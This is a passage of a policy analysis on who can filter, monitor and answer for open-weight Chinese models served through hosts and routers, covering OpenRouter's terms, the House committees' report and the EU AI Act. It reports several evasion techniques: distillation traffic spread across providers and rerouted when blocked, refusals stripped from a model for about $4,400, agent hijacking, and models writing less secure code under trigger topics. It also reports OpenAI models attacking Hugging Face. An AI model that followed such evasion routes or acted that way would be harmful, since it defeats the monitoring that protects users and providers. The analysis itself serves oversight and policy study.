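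### What OpenRouter requires and what it leaves to the hosts

OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 31 August, bind customers to OpenRouter's rules and to each model's terms. The table combines the *Terms of Service* with OpenRouter's privacy documentation.

| | OpenRouter's own rules | What depends on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Screens requests for child sexual abuse material; may block other input but has no duty to | Any filter the host applies |
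| Banned uses | Illegal activity, fraud and unapproved jailbreak testing, among others | The host's own list, which also binds the customer |
| Stored text | None by default, with exceptions for suspected child abuse material and some abuse prevention | None, text kept only to prevent abuse, or text kept for a stated period |
| Identity checks | Contact details such as an email address; more information on request | Limits on who may use a model, such as a ban on certain countries |
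| Response to abuse | Reports apparent child abuse material; can suspend or close accounts | Can ask OpenRouter to cut off a customer |
| Liability | Service sold "as is"; liability capped at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater | Whatever the host's terms provide |

Customers are "solely responsible" for reading the terms of every model they use and for any breach by their own users. With default routing, the hotel chain would need to read the terms of every host that might receive a guest's question, and keep checking them because continued use counts as accepting any changes. A small hotel chain is very unlikely to do all this. OpenRouter publishes links to the terms but warns that some may be wrong or missing.

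OpenRouter also makes customers responsible for evaluating the model's answers and adding suitable safeguards, but it forbids them to test a model with jailbreaks without its written approval. It says that many models' terms prohibit such tests, and that it often decides on requests within five business days. The rule is understandable, since an attacker could claim to be testing. But it means customers need permission to find out how their chatbots fail, even though they can put them online without testing them at all.

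A fraudster can open his own OpenRouter account instead of using the hotel's chatbot. OpenRouter may ask for an email address or other contact details, sells credit from $5 and accepts cryptocurrency. Its terms forbid fraud and the use of false identities to get around limits. It can demand more information to confirm that a customer is obeying a model's terms, but these powers help only after someone has noticed a problem.

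### Who can see the user and the pattern

A router divides up the information that someone would need to notice slow abuse. For the hotel's chatbot, the division looks roughly like this:

| | Who is writing | What they write | The pattern of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel chain | The guest, if it links chats to bookings | Everything, if it keeps logs | All use of its own chatbot |
| OpenRouter | The chain's account, and a label for the guest if the chain supplies one | Everything passes through, but it stores no text by default | Token counts and other metadata for every request |
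| Each host | A scrambled identifier for the chain or the guest | Only the requests it receives | Only its share |
| DeepSeek | Nothing, unless it is the host | Nothing, unless it is the host | Nothing, unless it is the host |

According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, a deployer can choose to attach a code for each end user to its requests. OpenRouter turns the code into a hash, a scrambled version that doesn't reveal the original, and passes the hash to the host. The host still doesn't know the user's name, but it can tell that twenty suspicious requests came from the same user and block only that user.

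If the chain doesn't send a code, all its guests look like one user to the host. A copy of the OpenRouter page on another site warns that a block triggered by one person can then affect the whole account. The chain has a practical reason to send codes, since without them one fraudster could get the chatbot blocked for everyone.

OpenRouter is the only company in the table that handles every request and also deals with every host. But the metadata it keeps by default includes details such as the length and speed of an exchange, not its content. It might show that an account had sent 5,000 requests of similar length in an hour, which could be phishing or a travel company translating its hotel descriptions. OpenRouter also sorts a small sample of prompts by subject, but unless a customer has agreed to let it use their text, it does this anonymously and can't trace a worrying prompt back to an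 account.

Some hosts keep text to prevent abuse. In its data policies, OpenRouter calls this "Safety Retention" and distinguishes it from zero retention, where a host doesn't routinely store anything after processing a request. OpenRouter doesn't consider hosts' retention policies when routing requests unless a customer asks it to. Customers can restrict their requests to zero-retention hosts, which also excludes hosts that keep text to look for abuse. A hotel chain may want this to protect its guests' privacy, but a fraudster with his own account can use the same setting. The screening for child sexual abuse material still applies to him.

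### What the September 2026 advisory says about routers

American security agencies have warned about this loss of visibility, though in connection with a different problem, the copying of American models by Chinese labs. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of doing this with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in breach of the American companies' terms.

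The agencies say that the Chinese labs sent some of their requests through aggregators (routers) "that automatically obfuscate user metadata", meaning information about the sender. A host typically knows a direct customer's account, payment method and network address, but when a request comes through a router, the host may know only that the router sent it, plus whatever identifier the router adds. OpenRouter's hashes let a host group requests from one source, but the host would need OpenRouter's help to learn who that source is.

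The NSA, CISA and FBI also describe how the labs spread their work over many providers, so that no single one would see enough to become suspicious, and switched automatically to another route when a provider tried to block them. A router does much the same for every customer to keep a service running. A fraudster who uses one therefore gets some of the benefits of an evasion technique without having to plan it, though this doesn't make the router itself suspect.

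The agencies recommend that model developers, clouds and aggregators compare what they see. That could work for a closed model such as Claude, because Anthropic loses business when someone copies its model and so has a strong reason to organise the effort. It would be harder for an open-weight DeepSeek model, because DeepSeek doesn't see the traffic on other companies' servers, and the hosts are competitors with no agreement to share abuse reports through DeepSeek. The recommendation could still be useful against phishing or malware, but someone would have to connect the hosts' reports.

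### Whether the hosts run the same model

The hosts may also differ in how they run the weights. Many use quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. OpenRouter acknowledges that some hosts use more heavily quantised versions that perform worse than the same model elsewhere. It lets customers limit how heavily a model is quantised, but it has no general quality score for sorting hosts.

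Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured some of these differences in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* using data from October to December 2025. The data came from AI Ping, a service their team runs to test hosts and route requests to them. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1.

Prices for popular models mostly stayed close to the lab's official price, but performance varied widely. Some hosts responded too slowly to fewer than 0.3 percent of requests, others to nearly 5 percent. Hosts also set different limits on how much text a model could take in at once, and their service changed over time, usually for the better. A customer that tests a hosted model in its first week may therefore be using a noticeably different service a few months later.

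The errors matter most for safety. Li and colleagues found that some hosts reported success but returned an empty answer, and others returned a generic server error. They didn't study how hosts report a filtered request. But if a host reported a block as a server error, a router might treat it as a breakdown and send the same request to the next host, which might answer it. If the host returned an empty answer, the hotel's software couldn't distinguish a filtered request from a service failure.

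The study doesn't show whether a DeepSeek model is more likely to write a phishing message when asked on one host than on another. It defines a hosted model by eight features, including the version, host, price and speed, but not the safeguards. Its formula for choosing the best host weighs delay, cost, speed and risk. The listed risks include timeouts, badly formatted answers, cut-off text, billing problems and changes to the model, but not harmful answers.

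The authors disclose that their connection to AI Ping creates a potential conflict of interest, since large differences between hosts make routing more valuable. Their evidence about Western hosts is limited. Only about 11 percent of requests appeared to come from outside China, and that figure may reflect network routes rather than users' locations. The study supports the point that a model's name doesn't determine the service, but the hotel chain can't use it to learn how Together AI differs from Groq.

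Li and colleagues did not check that every host was running the exact weights it advertised. They point to a 2024 paper, *Model Equality Testing*, which describes a statistical test for this. A tester collects one set of answers from the host and another from a reference copy of the model, then calculates whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same source. Comparing single answers wouldn't work, because a model often words its answer differently each time.

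Such a test can detect a change but not whether the change is dangerous. A host that added a good filter might fail the test because it blocked harmful answers that the reference copy gave. To compare safety, a researcher would have to send the same harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, to the same named model on many hosts and count the refusals. CAISI didn't do this, since it ran the weights on its own servers. Anyone who tried it through OpenRouter would first need written permission.

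Catalogue descriptions can mislead customers too. In its entry for Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, OpenRouter says that Microsoft retrained the model on 350,000 "safety-alignment samples". Those examples were about topics that R1 blocked. The separate safety set had 110,000 examples, about a third of the number in the catalogue.

### Licences that require a separate agreement

DeepSeek's MIT licence gives it no way to make hosts run its model well or safely. Some other Chinese labs have begun to ask more of large commercial users, with Moonshot's licences the clearest example.

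Kimi K2's licence, from July 2025, was the MIT licence with one addition, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Kimi K3's licence, published with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, keeps a similar rule and adds a stronger one for hosts. A company that sells access to language models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months.

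*Kimi's Tightrope* (Interconnected) calls that threshold "comically low" and argues that almost every cloud that resells models already exceeds it. Few customers can run K3 themselves instead of using these hosts, because the model is too large. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model at its release. Moonshot therefore has more influence over how hosts offer K3 than DeepSeek has over how they offer R1.

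The licence exempts companies that only pass requests to models hosted by others, so OpenRouter apparently doesn't need an agreement for its routing business. It also exempts end-user products with the model built into particular features. The hotel chain could probably run K3 in its own chatbot without asking Moonshot, though it would have to display the name if the product became large enough.

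None of these conditions requires a filter, a safety test, monitoring or a report of abuse. The Moonshot AI licence does require users to obey applicable laws, but they would have to do that anyway. It also excludes liability more explicitly than the MIT licence does, because it covers K3's output, such as the fraudster's phishing message, as well as the software.

The licence also relaxes some rules for customers who use K3 through "certified inference partners". It doesn't explain what certification requires, and neither does AWS's page on Kimi K2.5. Nothing in the licence suggests that Moonshot uses certification or the separate agreements to impose safety tests or filters.

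MiniMax has also moved away from permissive terms. An older MiniMax licence requires anyone who offers a product based on the model to display "Built with MiniMax AI", and anyone who uses it to build and release another model to start that model's name with "MiniMax". *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a post on the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that the licence for the newer M2.7 bans commercial use without written permission. Amazon's managed range in November 2026 included M2, M2.1 and M2.5 but not M2.7, possibly because of its licence.

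The naming rules exist to credit the lab, but they could also help with safety. A company that rents an AI product can look up tests of the underlying model only if it knows which model it is. The House committees have warned that companies can rename Chinese models without saying where they came from. Moonshot's rule is less useful for this than MiniMax's, because Moonshot's applies only to very large products and exempts those that use K3 through a certified partner.

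Moonshot's revenue threshold would also be a poor basis for safety rules because it exempts hosts that earn less than $20 million a year, which are the least likely to have staff who can test K3 or build a filter for it.

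## When no host stands between the model and its user

A company that downloads the weights and runs them itself does the host's job as well as the deployer's. If a hotel chain runs a Qwen chatbot on its own machines, no cloud provider screens guests' questions, keeps a log or emails the chain about suspected abuse. The chain has to provide any such safeguards itself or operate without them.

Companies rarely describe such arrangements in public, but Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, did so for a seven-month investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results on 20 November 2026 as "Beijing's AI Playbook". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees' description of these cases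 as "illustrative, not exhaustive".

### What the three companies told the committees

According to Uren, all three companies choose models for their performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Safety isn't on that list, but a company might still choose a model for its price and then build protections around it.

DoorDash says it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as "untrusted", accepts only secure file formats, checks each model file's cryptographic hash, and relies on overlapping guardrails. Some older types of model file can run hidden code when opened, which secure formats prevent. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and if it matches the original file's hash, nobody has altered the file on the way. Like Microsoft's malware scans, the format and hash checks protect computers but don't affect what the model writes.

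Checking the model's outputs before acting on them does more to limit bad behaviour. If a model that handles complaints proposes a $400 refund on a $12 meal, the software around it should compare the refund with the order before paying it. This works whether the mistake came from a fraudster's message, an instruction hidden in a document or a fault in training.

DoorDash has many models to protect in this way. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. It could switch away from most of them almost immediately, but replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months. If someone found a serious fault in such a model, DoorDash might have to work around it for months, with no host to patch it.

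Airbnb's assistant for guests and hosts is the closest of the three cases to the hotel chatbot. Bot Mutiny says the assistant runs on "US-based service provider infrastructure", which suggests that Airbnb rents the machines, but it is unclear whether the provider also runs the model. A provider that supplies only the hardware would probably have no practical way to filter conversations, while one that also runs the model would be Airbnb's host.

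Airbnb also customised its Qwen models. It told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". This puts Airbnb in roughly the same position as Perplexity and Microsoft when they retrained R1, so Alibaba's tests of Qwen don't establish how Airbnb's fine-tuned versions behave. But outsiders could at least test the Perplexity and Microsoft versions, because both companies published their retrained weights.

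According to IANS, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one. If Alibaba discovers a dangerous flaw in Qwen, it therefore has no contractual duty to warn Airbnb, and it may not know which version Airbnb uses.

Anysphere is different because it resells the model. It built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, programmers checking Composer 2's safety had no reason to look up tests of Kimi. Composer 2's users depend on Anysphere for what a host would otherwise supply, although they can review the code it writes before they run it.

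IANS reports no similar statement from Anysphere about agreements or payments. IANS, Bot Mutiny and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* also don't mention whether Anysphere used an inference company to train Composer 2 or to run it for customers. If an inference company runs the model, it might be able to filter or log requests, depending on the contract, but if Anysphere runs the model alone, nobody else can.

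SpaceX bought Anysphere in August 2026, and Cursor told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". This reason is commercial and political and doesn't imply that Anysphere found anything wrong with Kimi.

The committees also reviewed internal evaluation records, so the companies evidently did some testing. But neither Uren nor Bot Mutiny reports how often any of the companies' models failed. Most of the public information about the safeguards comes from what the companies told lawmakers who were investigating them.

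### Who owns and operates the server

Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server rather than who made the model. Semafor suggests her argument may reassure American firms "worried about data being sent to China".

It answers that worry well, as the committees themselves accept. Weights can't send data by themselves, because the software around them controls what goes out over the network.

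Some risk remains if the model can act. An agent that reads a guest's messages and can send emails might leak the messages even if it runs on an American server. CAISI found DeepSeek-based agents unusually easy to hijack. A hijacked agent would send the data to whoever planted the malicious instructions, who might have nothing to do with China. The deployer can reduce this risk by limiting whom the agent may contact.

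Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter with a related argument, that models people can modify and "run on their own infrastructure" give Americans greater control over technology they rely on. Microsoft has a commercial interest here because it rents out such infrastructure, but the argument is sound within limits, since the owner of a copy can retrain it and keep using it when the lab changes its terms.

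Moving a model to another server, however, doesn't change its weights, which carry whatever behaviour the lab trained into them. In April the committees warned Airbnb that Chinese models may "covertly censor and manipulate information", according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. If a Qwen model gives a slanted answer when a guest asks about a listing in Taipei, it will do so whether it runs in Virginia or Hangzhou.

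The committees also cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. This may have been unintentional, since training a model to avoid a subject could conceivably make it worse at other tasks that mention that subject. But a company that uses the code has the same vulnerability whether or not anyone intended it.

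| Concern | What an American server changes | What could deal with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Users' data going to China | Removes the direct route | Limits on what an agent can send and to whom |
| Weak refusals | Nothing | A content filter, or post-training |
| Censored or slanted answers | Nothing | Post-training, then tests on the topics concerned |
| Insecure code | Nothing | Review of the code before anyone runs it |
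| Harmful behaviour that appears only in rare conditions | Nothing | Tight limits on what the model can do |

Whoever operates the server can do most of the work listed in the last column, which is the best case for a broader reading of Sacks's argument. A careful operator can make a poorly behaved model reasonably safe for a particular job. But the operator has to know that this work is necessary, and someone can own a server without knowing that.

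The company that owns a server can also be different from the one that operates the model on it. If Airbnb rents bare machines, for example, the provider owns them and Airbnb operates the model. A server's location in the United States is weak evidence of whether either company has added a filter.

Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* also favours open weights because anyone can examine them, whereas only the developer can look inside a closed model. The committees reply, in effect, that "ordinary evaluations" may miss some faults. Both points can be true. A tester who tries thousands of ordinary coding tasks would probably never notice a weakness that appears only alongside a forbidden topic, but once somebody suspects it, open weights make it easy for others to check.

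### The committees' case and Lawfare's criticism

The chairmen of the two committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese AI models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear the same will happen with Chinese models. By the committees' figures, these models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year from the leading site for open models. In a recent independent ranking, the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

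The committees are also concerned about influence. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee writes that a company that adopts a model brings in the model developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices", and that those developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The committees also cite Chinese military procurement. One tender, for a cyber training facility, required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

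The military contracts don't show that DeepSeek helped the Chinese army, because the army can download DeepSeek's weights as easily as DoorDash can.

The Huawei comparison is also only partly convincing. A carrier has to send engineers to every mast to replace the equipment, while DoorDash says it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost at once. The comparison holds up better for models like Composer 2, which a company has renamed and built into something else, although users of such a model may not know whose it is, whereas carriers knew whose equipment they had bought.

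In Lawfare, Uren agrees with much of the report but calls it "a bit handwavy" about the specific security risks to companies. The committees warn that the risks are growing and that ordinary evaluations might not detect them. Uren replies that any AI system might have faults that are hard to find, and that a company should allow for this wherever the model comes from. He thinks DoorDash does this with its safeguards, and that a bigger danger is that American labs will fail to compete.

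His criticism is fair, because a warning about undetectable faults can't help a company choose between models unless there is reason to think one has more of them. The report also didn't establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or data leak because of a Chinese model, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak. The committees have a classified annex that may contain stronger evidence, but a hotel chain deciding whether to use Qwen can't read it.

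The committees cite a case in which someone reduced the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. They also cite an assessment that the model can build complete cyber exploits by itself. This is alarming evidence about attackers, but it doesn't show that Airbnb's customers are in danger, because a criminal can strip the safeguards from his own copy whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen.

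The finding about insecure code is more directly relevant to adopters, especially a company like Anysphere that sells a coding model. But Anysphere retrained Kimi before selling the result as Composer 2, so someone would have to test Composer 2 to know whether it has a similar fault.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, trusts companies much less than Uren does. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that they will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money upfront. DoorDash's answers are evidence against this as a general rule. But a company that can deploy 25 model families presumably has security engineers to spare. Montgomery's prediction seems more plausible for a small firm that downloads a model because it can't afford anything else.

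### Two break-ins in 2026

In two security incidents of 2026, Chinese open-weight models helped a victim in one case and, reportedly, an attacker in the other.

In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. After closed American models refused to help analyse the attack, the company used GLM 5.2 on its own hardware. It was therefore both operator and user, and no outside host could have intervened.

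The company was better off without a host. The American companies' safeguards blocked attack code, as intended, but couldn't distinguish a company investigating a break-in from one planning it. Brookings says that guardrails can make closed models impossible to use for finding and patching security holes. A provider can relax its safeguards for people it has checked, but a company in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers do this for defensive researchers, though academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get.

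The incident also casts some doubt on the view that safety depends only on who owns the server. OpenAI had trained the models that attacked Hugging Face and held their weights, so it had far more control over them than DeepSeek has over a downloaded copy of R1. That control meant OpenAI could intervene, but it didn't prevent the break-in.

The other case is harder to judge. Over a few days in late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, writes that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for penetration testing, which normally means an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A DeepSeek model powered the tool.

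It is unclear who ran that model, and this determines whether anyone could have stopped the attack:

- If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have blocked requests or closed the account. Its published standards for R1 forbid help with hacking, though its keyword check might have missed the requests.
- If he used another company's service, directly or through a router, that host could have done the same. Whether it would have noticed depends on its filters and records.
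- If he ran the weights on machines under his own control, no host was in a position to act. The only obstacle in the model would have been the refusals that DeepSeek trained into it, and he could have removed those.

Even an attentive host would have had difficulty telling a criminal from a legitimate tester. Security firms use penetration-testing tools on banks every day, with the banks' permission, and their requests to a model may look much like a criminal's. The host would need to know who the customer was and whether the bank had agreed. A host can demand proof of both before it allows this kind of work, but that makes the service less convenient for honest testers, who can run the weights themselves instead.

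The tool's developer is another party, absent from the hotel example. Foerster argues that much of the danger lies in such software, the "harness" that connects a model to other systems and lets it act. But the developer of an open-source harness, like the lab, cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded.

The chairmen call the bank breaches "an early warning". That warning applies to how criminals can use capable open models, and much less to companies that use the same models for customer support. Keeping DeepSeek out of American offices would not have stopped this attacker from using it.

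### What the chairmen propose

The report contains 12 recommendations by Garbarino and Moolenaar, both Republicans. None has become law, according to Yeni Safak. Several would affect who has to know about, test or answer for a Chinese model.

The most relevant proposal is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product, together with a standard for recording where each model came from. If Anysphere had supplied one with Composer 2, customers would have known from the start that it contained Kimi K2.5 and could have looked up the tests on that model.

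To be useful for safety, the list would have to show the hotel chain the exact version of the model, who had retrained it and, ideally, which tests they ran afterwards. A name alone wouldn't be enough, because Airbnb's customised Qwen and Alibaba's original could both appear as "Qwen" and behave quite differently. The list wouldn't settle who must fix a fault, but sellers would find it harder to claim they didn't know what was in their own products.

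The chairmen also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They would forbid buying such models with federal cybersecurity grants. An order made public in October already bars DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, and the chairmen would extend that restriction to other Chinese models.

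Such a ban would be hard to obey without the bill of materials. A contractor whose programmers used Composer 2 could have broken it without realising they were working with a Chinese model. Together, the two proposals would push contractors to ask their suppliers where their models come from, and the suppliers to find out.

A ban also treats a model's origin as a stand-in for its safety. It would exclude a Qwen model that a contractor had tested thoroughly and run behind a good filter, but allow a badly protected American model. A ban may be reasonable for a power station, where a fault that tests don't catch could do enormous damage, but it seems excessive for a chatbot that answers questions about a federal park's opening hours.

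In July the chairmen took a milder line with DoorDash. They acknowledged the practical reasons for using Chinese models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. That approach would give more weight to how a model is used than to who made it. Just Security has published a similar argument that the United States should gather the evidence government and industry need to manage the risks of Chinese models, rather than ban the models or ignore the risks.

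Some of the other recommendations could produce that evidence. The chairmen want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to set up shared facilities for testing American open-weight ones. They also want CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to coordinate reports of AI-related incidents, and a new independent board to investigate serious ones. After an attack like the one on the Korean banks, the board could try to establish which company had run the model and whether that company had missed any signs of abuse, information that nobody in the chain has much reason to publish voluntarily.

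Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* says that Trump administration officials have discussed a separate measure that would make companies such as Airbnb publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage the practice without restricting it. Disclosure might embarrass Airbnb into switching, but a guest who reads that the assistant runs on Qwen still won't know whether Airbnb has put a filter around it.

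None of the proposals that Yeni Safak, Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe would require a private company to filter, monitor or test a model it runs itself. Outside government work and critical infrastructure, the hotel chain could list its Qwen model correctly in a bill of materials and still let guests use it with no safeguards beyond Alibaba's training.

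## European and American law: who answers for the model

When Microsoft or Amazon serves DeepSeek-R1 unchanged, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, still treats DeepSeek as the model's "provider", the company answerable for it. The host runs the model and decides whether to filter it, but has almost no duties regarding the model itself.

The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. R1 is a model, while the hotel chain's chatbot is a system because it combines R1 with an interface, instructions and booking data. The rules for models cover "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations), according to its *General FAQ*. R1's training was well above that threshold.

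### How the Act identifies the legal provider

Under Article 3, a model's legal provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) expl ​ain how the Commission reads these terms. In one example, from the copy published by the trade site PPC Land (2025), a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository is the legal provider. This closely fits DeepSeek, so Hugging Face doesn't become answerable for R1 by storing the weights.

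Under the Act, the legal provider's duties depend on whether the model is open-source and whether it poses "systemic risk". The table combines the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* with the Commission's FAQ.

| Duty of the legal provider | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
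| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy on complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Act requires the developer of a closed model to give companies that build on it a good understanding of what it can and can't do. This is the duty that would help the hotel chain most, but open-source models are exempt, so DeepSeek doesn't have to do this for R1, although it chose to publish the model's failure rates. The Act also doesn't require the developer of an ordinary model, open or closed, to add a filter or keep harmful answers below any particular rate.

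A lab can lose the exemption if its licence is too restrictive. The Commission accepts conditions such as crediting the author, but not a ban on commercial use or a requirement to get a separate licence above a certain number of users. DeepSeek's MIT licence and Alibaba's Apache 2.0 licence should qualify. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 almost certainly doesn't, because large hosts need a separate agreement. Without the exemption, Moonshot would have to document K3 for the companies that build on it and appoint a representative in the EU. European customers may therefore learn more about K3 than about DeepSeek's models.

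According to PPC Land's copy of the guidelines, labs could still qualify while using proportionate licence terms to bar a model from applications where it would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights.

### Whether a host has duties of its own

On the Commission's reading, a host that serves R1 unchanged is not its legal provider, because the host didn't develop the model and DeepSeek had already made it available in Europe by publishing the weights. The Commission's guidelines list a cloud service among the ways to place a model on the market, but that example concerns when a model reaches the market, and the developer is still responsible for it.

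The host isn't responsible as an importer or distributor either. In the definitions reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, both terms refer to companies that supply AI systems. A European company that brings in a finished Chinese AI system can have duties as its importer, but a company that brings in a model alone has no equivalent role.

Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the key actors into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A host that only runs someone else's weights doesn't fit well into any of these groups. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes more generally that real AI supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles.

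A managed service such as Azure's, with an interface and a filter, is arguably already an AI system. Microsoft would then be the legal provider of that system, though still not of R1. This would matter most if a customer used the service for something the Act classes as high-risk.

Suppose the hotel chain uses Azure's R1 service to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes the legal provider of the result. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* then requires the original system's provider to help, including by disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". If Azure's service counts as a system, Microsoft might have to share its red team's findings on R1, which it has not yet disclosed. But Microsoft can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers may not turn the service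 into a high-risk system.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. A company that downloads R1 to rank applicants would apparently need an agreement with DeepSeek, which has little reason to negotiate one with each of its many users. If the company rents R1 from Microsoft or Amazon, the host seems to be the supplier, and providing this agreement may be the most practical duty the Act gives hosts. The requirement will take time to matter because the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties until December 2027 or later.

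None of this helps with the ordinary help-desk chatbot. The Act's allocation of responsibility makes sense for documents about training, which only DeepSeek can write, but works less well once the model is in use. The host can then stop the fraudster's requests, but the model rules don't require it to try.

### If the lab excludes Europe

Some Chinese labs try to stay outside the Act's scope. Tencent's licence for several Hunyuan models, for example, doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

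The Commission's guidelines cover part of this situation. If a lab first supplies a model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product that it sells in Europe, the lab is normally still the legal provider. But if the lab has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company is the provider instead.

The hotel chain would then have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen. It would also lose the open-source exemptions, because a licence that bars Europeans isn't open-source under the Act, and it would probably breach the licence.

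Responsibility is less clear if an American host merely rents the excluded model to European customers. The guidelines name the company that integrates the model into a system, which suggests that the hotel chain is responsible. But the chain could argue that the host brought the model to Europe, and the Commission gives no example that settles the question. The problem doesn't arise with R1, because the MIT licence has no territorial limit.

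### How much retraining creates a new legal provider

Microsoft changed R1's weights when it retrained the model to make MAI-DS-R1. According to PPC Land's copy of the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the legal provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of operations) used to train the original.

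The guidelines estimate a model's training compute with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, so the smaller number gives a better estimate of the work done. DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

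6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is about 1.1 × 10²⁴. Microsoft retrained the model on about 460,000 examples and hasn't published their length. The table assumes one pass through the examples.

| Assumed length of each example | Compute for the retraining | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.02% |
| 10,000 tokens | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 0.09% |
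| 128,000 tokens, the most the model can take in | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.2% |

The most realistic figure is probably between the first two rows, since R1's written reasoning can be long. Even the last row is far below the threshold.

The result is the same whichever number of weights one uses, because that number cancels out. Microsoft would have needed about 4.9 trillion tokens of new text, or nearly 11 million per example. Counting the compute that R1 used to write the answers wouldn't change the conclusion.

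A modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². MAI-DS-R1 is below that too. Perplexity's R1 1776 used only 40,000 prompts, so it is almost certainly below both thresholds.

DeepSeek is therefore probably still the legal provider of the model inside MAI-DS-R1, including the parts Microsoft changed. This is strange, because DeepSeek had no say in the changes and Microsoft published them under its own name.

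The Commission expects that using more compute to modify a model will change it more. That seems reasonable for capabilities, and in Microsoft's own tests MAI-DS-R1 reasoned about as well as the original model. But compute is a poor guide to how much a model's refusals have changed. Someone stripped most of the refusals from Zhipu's model for about $4,400. The Commission's indicative test would not make that person a legal provider, though a regulator could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant.

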